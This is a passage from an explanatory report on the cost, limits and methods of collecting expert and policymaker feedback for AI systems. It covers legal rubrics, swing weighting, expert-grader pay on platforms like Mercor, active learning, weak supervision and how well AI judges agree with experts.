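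So a rubric shouldn't reward the chatbot for every follow-up question. The lawyer could list the facts that would change the answer, and add a criterion that deducts points for requesting sensitive details that wouldn't change it. Before the chatbot asks for the listed facts, it should also warn users that their conversation may not be confidential.

### Writing criteria for one country's law

Legal evaluations with detailed criteria have begun to appear. *LexRubric* (2026) tests language models on 649 tasks from legal consultations and judicial examinations in China. Experts wrote 12,337 criteria, about 19 per task. The tasks were challenging for the 18 models tested, which had different strengths and weaknesses.

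*PLawBench* (2026) covers consultations with the public, case analysis and legal drafting. The consultation tasks test whether a model identifies the legal issues and clarifies the key facts, which many of the workshop participants wanted. Its rubrics also cover procedure, strategy and professional norms.

A developer in Ohio could learn from how these tests are built, but couldn't use LexRubric to check advice about an Ohio eviction. The paper warns that a model good at another country's law may do badly on LexRubric's tasks. Medical criteria also vary between countries, because the available drugs and official guidelines differ, but HealthBench could still combine the work of doctors from many countries.

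To save work, a practitioner could keep two lists of criteria. The first would apply almost anywhere and include items such as "asks where the tenant lives" and "tells the tenant to find out the deadline for replying to the court". The second would cover one state's deadlines and exceptions, and a lawyer from that state would need to review it whenever the law changed.

### Whose decision is it?

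Policymakers can also spot faults in particular outputs. *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) describes a city that had bought an AI tool for assessing its roads. A council member noticed that the scores favoured spending in some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods. The city asked the vendor for an explanation, but the vendor refused, saying the information was proprietary. The feedback was clear, but the city could not act on it by changing the model.

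Much of what policymakers contribute, however, concerns goals and trade-offs. Data can show a city how many dangerous homes it would miss if it spread its inspections more evenly, but not how many misses it should accept. If policymakers don't make that decision, someone else will. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) points out that choosing a system's inputs and data can amount to making policy, and that outside developers often make these choices without public debate.

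A doctor's feedback matters because of what the doctor knows. A policymaker's feedback may also come with a mandate, the authority to make decisions on other people's behalf, given by an election, a law or an appointment. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed 16 people at three US public agencies, and two of their accounts show how much this authority matters.

In one account, an agency had finished building a tool to score the risk that a child was being mistreated. A director from a minority group, who had been a teenage parent and whose family had once come to the attention of child services, doubted that the tool would have helped them. The agency never used it. The developers' manager thought the director was mistaken, because the tool would probably have rated the family as very low risk. In the other, a member of a research team had questioned for years whether such tools served the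 agency more than the public, and said that people were tired of hearing it.

The two had similar doubts, but only the director could stop a project. That doesn't show the director had the better argument, so a developer who wants to know whether a tool is a good idea should listen to both, and should also find out which of them can make the decision.

Staff, rather than elected officials, often answer the developer's questions. The 16 people in the study were six agency leaders, six researchers and developers, and four people who worked in frontline roles or managed frontline staff. The researchers' contacts at each agency determined who took part. Staff may understand the work far better than an elected official does, but an adviser who says the mayor would accept more false alarms is predicting a decision the mayor hasn't made.

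*Deciding how to respond* (2025) suggests that groups discussing an AI system should begin with a document that states their authority and its limits, and should keep a record of the arguments. For a small project, half a page might be enough. It could say who is answering, which questions they can settle, who has to confirm the rest, and when to ask again, for example after an election.

### Who had a say in Allegheny County?

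In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, an AI tool to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It uses county records to score each report from 1 to 20. The first version predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years if the county investigated, and whether someone would report the child again if it didn't.

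Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes six meetings that the county held about the project after choosing a research team from 15 proposals. Three took place early on, with funders and important outside organisations. The other three were open to the community, and the county invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union, to discuss the work so far, the timetable and the results. The project was already under way when these groups commented on it.

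The department says feedback from the meetings influenced the tool throughout its development, but it gives no example in that answer. An outside evaluation, *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), found that community stakeholders liked the presentations. Scott Hollander, who ran an advocacy organisation for children in the welfare system, told the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* in 2017 that he had attended several meetings and thought people took the comments seriously.

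Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, are much more critical. They studied 22 public documents about three US projects, including eight documents about Allegheny. The people consulted there included county staff, service providers, advocacy groups and a family court judge, but no document listed among the participants the families whose records the tool uses. The county's documents also didn't show that it had considered the objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to a child.

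Pandey and Saxena argue that agencies tend to record comments that fit their existing categories and lose objections to the whole project. Their method can't establish who spoke at the open meetings, so some families may have attended. Even so, a developer reading the official record would not have learned what those families thought.

The reasons for later changes are better documented. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) explains how the second version differed from the first, which it replaced in late 2018.

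| Change | Reasons given |
|---|---|
| The tool no longer predicted repeat reports. | Repeat calls could come from custody disputes, and the predictions over-represented black children. Screening staff were less convinced that high-scoring reports needed investigating. A check against hospital records found no added value. |
| The tool began to use the type of mistreatment alleged. | Staff relied heavily on this, and leaving it out may have made the scores less convincing to them. |
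| The tool stopped using records of welfare benefits. | The records had changed and no longer matched the data behind the first version. |

The views of screening staff therefore contributed to one change and probably to another. The county gave a technical reason for dropping the benefits records, though the change may look like a response to the objection about poverty. Unless a team writes down who asked for a change and why, nobody can later tell whether the consultation made a difference.

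The county also changed its policy on how staff use the scores. If a report scored above 17 and involved a child aged 16 or under, the county would investigate unless a supervisor gave written reasons not to. About 24% of reports met these conditions. Data can show how many more families the county would investigate with a cut-off of 15, but someone with a mandate has to decide whether the extra investigations are justified.

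Oakland, California, legally requires consultation on surveillance technology. Its city council can approve a new system only after considering a recommendation from a Privacy Advisory Commission, which has no veto, and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena consider this much stronger than Allegheny's meetings, although the commission's nine members were volunteers without full-time staff. According to a lawsuit, the police and the city attorney's office failed to give the commission documents it had requested.

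### Asking before anyone builds the tool

In *The Situate AI Guidebook* (2024), Kawakami, Coston and colleagues tried to start such discussions earlier. Over eight months, they worked with 32 people from four public agencies and three advocacy groups: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and 11 community advocates. One advocate complained that agencies put off involving the community until "the feedback is provided but the tool is already created".

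Participants suggested questions that an agency should discuss before deciding to build or buy a tool, and commented on one another's suggestions. The finished guidebook contains 132 questions, including what evidence there is that the problem exists, and what new problems the tool might cause elsewhere even if it did its job perfectly.

The consultation also changed the guidebook. The researchers had planned to require everyone at a meeting to agree on a recommendation before a project could go ahead, but they dropped the rule after participants said it could be impractical and wasn't necessary. Instead, whoever fills in the report template gives the main arguments against the recommendation and explains how the agency will address them. Some frontline workers also wanted to meet on their own first, because they might find it hard to raise concerns in front of more senior colleagues.

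The agencies planned to try the guidebook, but the study doesn't test whether it leads to better decisions. Elected officials were not one of the groups taking part in this study or in the interviews at three agencies, so both provide little evidence about them. None of these public-sector studies had policymakers judge a model's outputs and then measured whether their feedback improved the model, so developers have to borrow methods from other fields.

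### Putting numbers on a trade-off

One such method is swing weighting, which decision analysts use when a choice involves several goals. Suppose a city wants a model to decide which rented homes its inspectors visit first. The developer has trained three versions, and no version is best at everything. Asking an official whether safety matters more than fairness won't help much, because the answer depends on how much of each is at stake. Swing weighting asks about specific improvements instead:

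1. The developer finds the worst and best result for each goal among the three versions.
2. The official imagines a model with the worst result on every goal, and chooses the one they would most like to move from worst to best. That move scores 100.
3. The official ranks the other moves and scores each against the 100.
4. The developer normalises the scores, dividing each by their total so that the weights add up to 1.

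In this invented example, the official's scores add up to 200.

| Goal | Worst | Best | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of serious hazards inspected within a week | 60% | 80% | 100 | 0.50 |
| Difference in that share between the richest and poorest districts | 15 points | 5 points | 70 | 0.35 |
| Average wait for other complaints | 40 days | 20 days | 30 | 0.15 |

The developer then rates each version from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on every goal, multiplies by the weights and adds up the results.

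| Version | Hazards | Difference | Wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% (1) | 15 points (0) | 30 days (0.5) | 0.575 |
| B | 70% (0.5) | 5 points (1) | 40 days (0) | 0.600 |
| C | 60% (0) | 10 points (0.5) | 20 days (1) | 0.325 |

Version B wins narrowly. Version A would have won if the official had scored the difference between districts below 65 instead of at 70. Few people can be sure that an improvement is worth 70 and not 60, so the developer should tell the official how close the result is and discuss that score again.

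The method can also help with training. In the reoffending example, the practitioner had to choose λ, the strength of a penalty. A developer could train versions with different values of λ and use the official's weights to choose between them.

The weights apply only to the ranges the official saw. If the developer adds a version with a difference of 25 points between districts, the move from worst to best on that goal becomes twice as large, so the official has to score the goal again. People may also give a goal such as fairness the same score whatever the range, because they are thinking about how important it is in general.

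The official may not agree with the assumptions behind the arithmetic. One is that an improvement from 60% to 70% is worth as much as one from 70% to 80%. Another is that a shorter wait can make up for uninspected hazards. If the law forbids a difference of more than 10 points between districts, the developer should remove version A before calculating anything. The goals also overlap, because inspecting more hazards in the poorest districts both raises the overall share inspected and narrows the difference between districts.

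An official may also not want a document showing that they gave shorter waits less than half as much weight as fairness between districts, because a political opponent could quote it. Vague goals sometimes help people with different priorities support the same policy. And if the developer averages the scores of a safety officer and a finance director, no council has approved the resulting weights.

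Staff can still use swing weighting to narrow down the options, then take the remaining choice to someone with a mandate, such as the council member, who doesn't need to see the weights. The developer can explain that under version B, inspectors would reach 70% of serious hazards within a week, instead of 80% under version A, and other complaints would wait ten days longer, but the difference between the richest and poorest districts would fall from 15 points to 5. The council member can then say whether that trade-off is acceptable.

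## What does expert time cost, and what limits it besides money?

A council member might need ten minutes to decide whether a trade-off is acceptable, but grading a few thousand chatbot answers takes doctors or lawyers hundreds of hours, and they usually expect to be paid. Companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI's Outlier now recruit professionals as contractors to write test cases, rubrics and corrections, mostly for large AI companies. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold (2026) quotes an analyst's estimate that this market is worth at least $17 billion.

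### What the advertisements offer

Mercor's *Physician Expert Network* offers doctors $110 to $250 an hour. The Swedish business site Dagens PS found the same range in Mercor's advertisements in 2026, and $60 to $150 for lawyers. The top of the doctors' range seems to be for scarce specialists, since a January 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article, republished by Mint, mentions up to $250 for a dermatologist. By contrast, Mercor's *Healthcare & Clinical Experts* lists $130 to $180 for recent work in internal medicine, emergency medicine and cardiology, and rates starting at $50 for projects on how hospitals run.

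The often-repeated figure of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys comes from a Bloomberg report, summarised by PYMNTS, on recruiters' advertisements. OpenTrain AI's advertisement *Civil Rights Attorney, BigLaw* (2026), posted on 5 August, offers $140 to $400 an hour. It may not be the one Bloomberg saw, but if it is, an attorney hired at the bottom of the range would earn about a third of the reported figure.

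Other offers fall in between. In January, Outlier's *Radiologists Needed for AI Training* (2026) offered up to $120. In February, LinkedIn's *Legal AI Trainer, $150-$200/hour* (2026) sought senior US attorneys. By November, Outlier was advertising up to $180 for US doctors, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026).

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the rates that platforms advertise on their public job boards. In the four weeks to 4 December 2026, the median hourly rate ranged across platforms from $37 to $180 in medicine and nursing, and from $20 to $141 in law. Some of this gap reflects where the platforms hire and differences in the work, since nurses and surgeons fall into the same category. Even so, someone who budgets from a single advertisement could be wrong by a factor of five.

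### What the experts receive

There is much less information about what experts earn. Dagens PS reports that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told the magazine *Fast Company* that Mercor's contractors average about $125 an hour, while the company's page for experts gives $111. An earlier article, El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei*, gives an average of about $90, with some generalists barely making the minimum wage and some doctors making $250 or $300. All three averages come from Mercor and cover every kind of work, so none is specific to doctors or lawyers.

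In one listing for biotech scientists, Mercor says most past contracts paid $110 to $125 an hour, a far narrower range than it advertises to doctors. Luca Sessini, an Italian lawyer, told *Fast Company* that legal assignments start at about $80. Arshom Foroutan, a doctor, told the magazine that the hourly pay matched a doctor's salary.

An expert's real rate also depends on how many hours the platform pays for. A doctor who works ten hours at $150 an hour but is paid for eight earns $120 an hour. Plaintiffs in a Texas lawsuit described by Infobae allege that Mercor deducted hours before paying and misclassified lawyers, doctors and engineers as independent contractors. In a California case, Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle workers' claims over unpaid wages and expenses, but denied breaking the law. The judge had not given final approval by 17 November 2026.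 Outlier's terms allow it to delay or suspend payment while it investigates a contractor.

The buyer pays more than the expert receives, because the platform keeps a share. According to Dagens PS, Mercor pays out more than $4 million a day, and its gross revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026. Four million dollars a day is $1.46 billion a year, or 73% of that revenue. If the same share applied to doctors, an AI company would pay about $151 an hour for a doctor who receives $110, and $342 for one who receives $250. These estimates are rough, because the payout and revenue figures may cover different periods.

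Some suppliers do quote the price the buyer pays. Lawclerk's *Legal AI Enhancement* offers attorneys at $75 to $150 an hour, including project management. Assembling a team usually takes one to two weeks, or two to four for highly specialised work.

### Is there a shortage of experts?

Foody told *Fast Company* that demand from AI companies is three to four times what Mercor can supply. The claim covers only his company's orders, and he has an interest in making it because strong demand attracts investors and experts.

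Mercor's *Medical Expert (M.D./D.O.)*, a standing listing for physicians, stays open whether or not there is any work. Doctors who join the pool may wait a week or several months for a suitable project. If every specialty were short of people, few qualified physicians would have to wait months. More likely, AI companies suddenly want many people from one specialty and then stop needing them.

The size of Mercor's network is a poor guide to how many experts are available. Foody told *Fast Company* it had more than 100,000 experts. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, then gave a figure of more than five million in November and described them as getting paid. If the company still paid out about $4 million a day, that would be 80 cents per person per day. Most of the five million can't be doing regular paid work, so a practitioner who needs six paediatric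 cardiologists next month has to ask whether six will be available.

### Working out a budget

The cost of a grading project is roughly:

items × graders per item × minutes per judgement ÷ 60 × hourly rate

Suppose the tenancy lawyer and a colleague each grade the chatbot's 30 replies, at five minutes a reply. That takes 30 × 2 × 5 ÷ 60 = 5 hours, or $300 to $750 at the rates Mercor advertises to lawyers. A legal-aid organisation could probably afford this once, but grading replies after each of ten rounds of changes would cost $3,000 to $7,500.

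HealthBench, a large project, used 60,896 physician verdicts on answers, counting each grader's verdict separately. At three minutes each, the verdicts would take about 3,045 hours and cost $335,000 to $761,000 at Mercor's advertised rates for doctors. These are not OpenAI's actual costs, and the three minutes is a guess. A long conversation might take ten minutes to read, but a doctor who has just read it might need only seconds to apply a second criterion. At five minutes per verdict, the upper estimate rises to $1.27 million.

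The formula covers only the grading. Experts also need training, and a physician listing on Mozibox requires a paid course of two to three hours before work begins. When graders disagree, as they did on 22.5% of HealthBench's cases, someone may have to resolve the disagreement. The table adds these two costs to the example, assuming a 2.5-hour course for each of the 186 physicians and a ten-minute discussion among three physicians for each disputed case.

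| Work | Hours | Cost at $110 to $250 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Grading 60,896 verdicts | 3,045 | $335,000 to $761,000 |
| Training 186 physicians | 465 | $51,000 to $116,000 |
| Discussing 6,640 disputed cases | 3,320 | $365,000 to $830,000 |
| Total | 6,830 | $751,000 to $1.71 million |

Under these assumptions, settling the disagreements takes more expert time than the original grading. A ten-minute discussion among three people takes 30 minutes of expert time, while separate grading by two people takes six. Asking a third physician for a three-minute verdict on each disputed case would take only 332 hours, but the verdict wouldn't explain why the first two disagreed.

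Recruitment costs money too. Someone has to check licences and interview applicants, and Mercor also pays a referral fee of 20% of a new expert's earnings, up to four times the expert's hourly rate. For a doctor on $150 an hour, the fee could be up to $600.

The budget also leaves out repeat rounds. When the practitioner retrains the chatbot, it gives new answers, and the old verdicts don't apply to them. Nor does the budget include the time to write the rubrics. At five minutes for each of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, which is probably optimistic for a carefully worded medical criterion, the writing would take another 4,047 hours.

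### What one legal dataset cost

Few projects publish enough detail to check such a budget. An older exception is CUAD, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues released in 2021. Law students and lawyers went through 510 commercial contracts and marked 41 categories of clause that a reviewer would look for. The team conservatively valued this work at over $2 million. They based the figure on at least four reviews of each of 9,283 pages, at five to ten minutes per review and $500 an hour.

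Those assumptions give between 3,094 and 6,189 hours, or about six to twelve hours per contract. At $500 an hour, the total is between $1.5 million and $3.1 million. But $500 was an assumed price for legal work and doesn't show what the annotators were paid. At the rates Mercor advertised to lawyers in 2026, the same hours would cost between $186,000 and $928,000. Most of the difference from the original valuation comes from the hourly rate, so a dataset's "value" is not a reliable guide to what a similar one would cost to make.

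The estimate also leaves out training. CUAD's law students received 70 to 100 hours, compared with the two or three hours on the Mozibox listing. Practising professionals cost more per hour than students but should need much less training, so they may be cheaper overall for a small dataset.

Yang and colleagues reported how long the lawyers took for JudgmentBench, a more recent benchmark, but not what they were paid. At $60 to $150 an hour, a two-minute choice between two pieces of legal work would cost $2 to $5, and a rubric score, which takes nearly five minutes, would cost about $5 to $12. These figures exclude the cost of writing the tasks and rubrics.

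The cost per finished item can be much higher when a project discards most of its material. HealthBench Professional kept 525 of 15,079 candidate tasks, or about one in 29. If a physician had spent ten minutes on each candidate, the test would have taken nearly five hours of work per finished task.

### Clinics, courts and fatigue

A higher fee can persuade more doctors to take part, but each doctor still has only so many spare hours. El Cronista describes Melania Poonacha, a hospital paediatrician who works 50 to 60 hours a week on the night shift. On her days off, she spends about ten more hours having a model interpret laboratory results and evaluating its work. Ten doctors who each had ten spare hours a week would need about 30 weeks to complete the 3,045 hours in the HealthBench example.

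Many projects require more than that. Mercor's physician network typically requires 15 to 30 hours a week, and the Mozibox listing specifies 20 to 40 hours a week for at least three months. A doctor with a full-time hospital job could hardly accept either without giving up shifts. Those who can accept may include excellent doctors who work part-time or have recently retired, but anyone hiring them should find out how recently they treated patients. Mercor asks that physicians be in active practice, or have practiced recently enough that they can still explain their reasoning.

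Lawyers' free time depends on their clients and the courts. Sara Kubik, an attorney with her own practice, told the *Wall Street Journal* that she trains AI during slow months. A tenancy lawyer may be too busy to help after eviction law changes, which is when a chatbot's legal information most needs checking. Someone seeking feedback can plan around a trial date or a doctor's rota only if they ask about it before setting a deadline.

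Platforms can also make scheduling harder by announcing work at short notice. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes an article by Josh Dzieza for The Verge and *New York Magazine*, in which contractors celebrate when new tasks are announced at 7 p.m. One asks how long the tasks will last, because "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not". Nobody answers, and the contractors exchange tips for staying awake.

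Experts are unlikely to make their best judgements in those conditions. Even the university consultants who helped InstructAI, who could choose their own hours, tired of the simulator after two or three conversations. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 platform workers, and nearly all described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay, according to Infobae. Cutting the time allowed from five minutes to three reduces a budget by 40%, but a doctor may then skim the patient's history. The formula doesn't account for this, so a team that shortens its tasks should check whether the judgements change.

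### Conflicts of interest and secrecy

Some experts have the time and knowledge to judge an answer but shouldn't, because they have a conflict of interest. A cardiologist who receives fees from a drug company has one when grading advice about that company's drug. A lawyer whose clients are mostly landlords may know eviction law very well, but the builders of a tenants' chatbot would want to know about those clients. Builders can ask experts to declare such interests and assign the affected cases to someone else, though in a small specialty there may be nobody else.

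The job can also create a conflict of interest. An expert who hopes for more work from an AI company might hesitate to fail too many of its model's answers. An expert hired to write questions that a model gets wrong may instead be tempted to call a reasonable answer a mistake. Paying experts the same amount whatever their verdict would remove part of the temptation.

Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor's contractors work under strict non-disclosure agreements. A doctor who isn't allowed to discuss a case can't ask a colleague about it, as many doctors would with a difficult patient. An academic may not want to spend months on work they can never publish or describe to a future employer.

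Contracts can put experts off before they start. Mint reports that Laura Kittel, an academic, read her contract as giving Mercor's client free use of her existing and future papers. When she tried to change it, the company's AI assistant replied that she couldn't. Mercor says the terms cover only material that a worker chooses to use in a project. A clearer contract might have prevented the dispute at almost no cost.

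AI companies have reason to keep their projects secret, because a published test question can end up in a model's training data and a project can reveal a company's plans. But a confidentiality agreement doesn't guarantee secrecy. According to El Cronista, a data leak at Mercor led Meta to suspend its work with Mercor indefinitely.

### Experts who use AI to do the work

A Mercor spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company has caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI they were supposed to assess. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to prevent this. No public figure exists for how many people do it, and the software would presumably miss a doctor who consults a chatbot on a phone.

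A buyer in this situation pays a doctor's rate for a chatbot's opinions. The buyer may then use those opinions to check an AI judge and find that the judge's verdicts closely match them. If the same model produced both, the match is not evidence that either is correct. Higher pay doesn't solve this, because it also raises the reward for finishing quickly.

A total ban on graders using AI could be hard to justify, because doctors increasingly use it in their ordinary work and a model might remind a grader of a drug interaction they had forgotten. But the practitioner collecting the verdicts needs to know which ones the expert reached without AI. Experts could record their own verdict first, then consult a model and note anything that changed their mind. A short conversation about a few verdicts would also help show whether the expert can explain them.

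### Training a replacement

Some experts dislike the idea of teaching a machine to do their job. Katie Williams, who trained as a video editor and now rates AI-generated videos, told the *Wall Street Journal* that she jokes with friends about training AI to take her job someday. Colleagues in her online work group were also uneasy but felt they had few other options. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes professionals affected by layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees facing a poor job market.

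Others see the work differently. Alice Chiao, an emergency doctor who used to teach at Stanford, told Gold that she wants to make medical answers safe and hopes AI will take over paperwork so that doctors can spend more time with patients. Poonacha says she does the work because she doesn't want to become obsolete. Kubik rejects the idea that AI will replace lawyers, though she thinks some legal assistants' jobs may be less secure.

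These interviews are with people who accepted the work, so we can't tell from them how many doctors and lawyers refused, or whether a higher fee would have changed their minds. Someone recruiting experts can at least explain what the system is for, and should avoid promising that no job will change.

Mistakes also become harder for experts to find as models improve. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who works for Surge AI, designs problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years. Dagens PS reports that when he enters them into the latest version of ChatGPT, he sees the answer half an hour later. In fields where this happens often, each useful mistake takes more hours to find and fewer people can find one, so buying more hours from the same experts may produce very little.

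### Hospitals and public bodies

A large AI company can buy most of the expert time it needs. For example, it can pay a platform to find 50 dermatologists for two weeks of work. Physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 responses for OpenAI by June 2026. If each review took three minutes and was paid at Mercor's advertised rates, the work would cost between $3.9 million and $8.8 million, a small sum for a leading AI company, though a large one for a hospital department.

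A hospital already employs the doctors it needs and doesn't have to check their licences or explain its patients and procedures to them. But it lacks spare clinical time. If a cardiologist with 20-minute appointments leaves a clinic for three hours to grade answers, nine patients have to wait. The lost appointments won't appear on an invoice, so a manager can easily approve the project without reducing anyone's other duties. The doctors then do the grading in the evening, or don't do it. A hospital that takes the work seriously should put it in the rota and arrange cover.

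Like InstructAI's consultants, hospital staff may be more willing to help their own institution than a company. But junior doctors may hesitate to criticise a system that the head of their department has championed, so the hospital could collect comments anonymously.

Public bodies usually have less freedom over whom they pay and how. Purchasing rules may require competing bids even for a modest contract, and conflict-of-interest rules may forbid officials from accepting a fee from the company that sells the tool. Public records laws can conflict with the secrecy that AI companies expect. If a city wants residents to see why its staff objected to a model, it should agree on this with the supplier before signing the contract.

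Some public bodies rely on unpaid volunteers. Members of Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission could need several evenings to read a long technical document. Other questions, such as which risks a city should accept, need an answer from an official with the authority to decide, and the agency can't hire a substitute. A practitioner can pay another tenancy lawyer if the first is in court all month, but has to wait for the council to vote.

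## How can a few hours of expert time be made to go further?

Suppose a legal-aid project has 3,000 logged chatbot replies and ten hours of a tenancy lawyer's time. Reading every reply would take 250 hours at five minutes each. The lawyer could instead read a selection, write rules that label the rest, set a standard for an AI judge to apply, or correct the chatbot's drafts. InstructAI's developers took two other shortcuts by generating synthetic dialogues and standing in for the experts themselves.

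### Sending experts the uncertain cases

In active learning, a model helps to choose which cases the expert labels. Suppose the practitioner has trained a small program on a few hundred replies labelled by the lawyer, so that it can flag dangerous ones. For each new reply, the program estimates the probability *p* that the lawyer would call it dangerous. In uncertainty sampling, a common way to select cases, the practitioner sends the lawyer the replies with *p* closest to 0.5, where the program is least certain. The practitioner then retrains the program on the new labels, recalculates the probabilities and selects again.

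With two categories, the least certain replies are those with *p* closest to 0.5. With more categories, practitioners often use entropy, which adds up a term for each one:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

With two categories, entropy runs from 0, when the program gives one category a probability of 1, to 1, when it gives each a probability of one half. Replies with a *p* of 0.97, 0.20 and 0.55 have entropies of 0.19, 0.72 and 0.99, so the lawyer would read the third reply first. Labeling the first reply would probably only confirm the program's prediction.

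That reasoning depends on the probabilities being roughly right. If none of the labelled replies got a court deadline wrong, the program may rate a reply with that mistake as 97% safe, and the lawyer will never see it. The rule also tends to pick near-copies. If one reply on mould gets an uncertain rating, forty similar replies probably do too, and the lawyer learns little from reading them all.

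*Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2019) found that active learning, in which a model helps choose the cases to label, beat random selection for some models and subjects, but that the gains did not carry over reliably to others. A team can't easily tell in advance whether it will benefit, because a proper comparison means labelling a second, random set, which uses up the time it hoped to save. The paper also found that cases selected with one model did not consistently help a different model trained on them later, which is a serious drawback for a chatbot team that changes its underlying model every few months.

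In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) got worse results with questions about pictures, where a wide range of active learning methods failed to beat random selection. They traced the failure to groups of questions that the methods kept choosing but the models could not learn to answer, such as those that needed outside knowledge. A tenancy chatbot would have the same problem if the right answer depended on a lease that nobody had uploaded. The program would stay uncertain however many such replies the lawyer labeled.

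A newer approach has people check a language model's labels where they look doubtful. *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort* (Tavakoli and Zamani, 2025) tested this on ratings of the multiple-choice questions that a search engine shows when a query is ambiguous. Four language models each produced a rating and a confidence score for it. People then checked the cases where the confidence scores were low on average or varied widely between models. Labelling about 10% of the data by hand was enough to choose the cut-off for human checking, and the method reduced human effort by 24% to 45% with little loss of quality.

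The human ratings came from online crowd workers, so the saving might differ for doctors. Tavakoli and Zamani also found that the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. If all four models confidently make the same mistake, nobody checks it.

Uncertain cases may also be the ones on which experts disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas found that HealthBench's physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between. Part of this is arithmetic, since an answer that half the physicians pass must have divided them. But a weaker version of the pattern remained when they estimated an answer's quality without using the verdicts they were trying to explain. If a model's predictions are also uncertain for these borderline answers, active learning will use expert time on labels that a second doctor would often reverse.

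Choosing some cases at random is a simple safeguard. If the lawyer has time to review 30 replies, the practitioner might select 20 by uncertainty and 10 at random. The random ten can expose confident mistakes, and only they give an unbiased estimate of how often the chatbot's replies are dangerous, though a very rough one. If the lawyer finds nothing wrong with any of the ten, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

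### Rules that label thousands of cases

Sometimes an expert can turn the reason for a label into a rule that a computer can apply. Weak supervision trains a model on labels produced by several such rules, even though each rule is sometimes wrong. The lawyer might write three rules that mark a reply as dangerous: one if it contains "ignore" near "notice", one if it mentions court papers without a deadline, and one if it suggests withholding rent without mentioning eviction. When the rules conflict, the simplest solution is to take a majority vote.

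Suppose three rules each give the right label 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three rules are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, as it would be for three equally accurate doctors whose errors were independent. But it is easy to write rules that make the same errors. If two of them look for the word "ignore", both will wrongly flag "Don't ignore this notice", and the third can't outvote them. If those two are always right or wrong together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, which is no better than using one rule. Some software gives more weight to rules that often agree with others. This makes the problem worse unless the practitioner accounts for the overlap, because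 two near-copies agree even when they are wrong.

These rules only have to produce useful training labels, whereas MYCIN's had to be good enough to advise on a patient. The model trained on the labels reads the whole reply, so it may pick up signs of danger that no rule mentions. Random errors in the labels tend to cancel out over thousands of examples, but the model learns any systematic error.

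In *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning*, Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2020) measured the time saved in medicine. Developers and clinicians spent days writing rules that labelled scans and other recordings based on the reports doctors had already written about them. The team then used these labels to train models to interpret the scans and recordings directly. On a 100-point measure of how well they ranked cases, these models came within 1.75 points, on average, of models trained on labels that had taken physicians years to produce by hand. The team estimated the time saving at 96%.

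That figure leaves out the time doctors spent writing the reports, which the hospitals needed anyway. Chatbot logs usually come with no such commentary, though the tenancy project might have some if supervising attorneys had left notes on past conversations. Without notes, the rules have to detect dangerous advice from the reply alone, and the worst advice may be worded just like good advice.

### Letting an AI judge apply the standard

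A lawyer can write into a rubric once that a reply about court papers must mention the deadline, and an AI judge can then check every reply from every later version of the chatbot. This saves the lawyer's time only if the AI judge's verdicts match the lawyer's. To interpret the match rate, practitioners also need to know how often two lawyers agree with each other.

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test that didn't use detailed rubrics. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose between two chatbot answers to each of 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, then judged them again with instructions to act as an expert in the field. Members of the public also judged the answers, and GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields, considerably more often than with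 the experts.

The reasons each side gave help explain the gap. GPT-4 tended to treat longer, more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts worried that such answers could overwhelm a client. One psychologist called an answer "harmful, bad" because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked problems like this.

Later tests asked judges whether an answer met a particular criterion, and measured accuracy with macro F1. For each possible verdict, "met" and "not met", this calculates

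F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + misses)

and then averages the two results. A perfect judge scores 1. The average guards against judges that nearly always give the same verdict. A judge that passed every HealthBench answer would agree with the physicians 77% of the time, but its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", giving a macro F1 of about 0.44. HealthBench's actual grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709.

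*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed comparison. The team, at the Chinese company Alibaba, built a test of 2,500 medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria written by doctors. Two separate groups, of 90 and 45 physicians, applied the criteria to 11 models' answers on 250 of the cases. The researchers compared both groups with GPT-5.1 and with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training Qwen3-8B on physicians' verdicts.

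| AI judge | Measure | Judge and experts | Experts among themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
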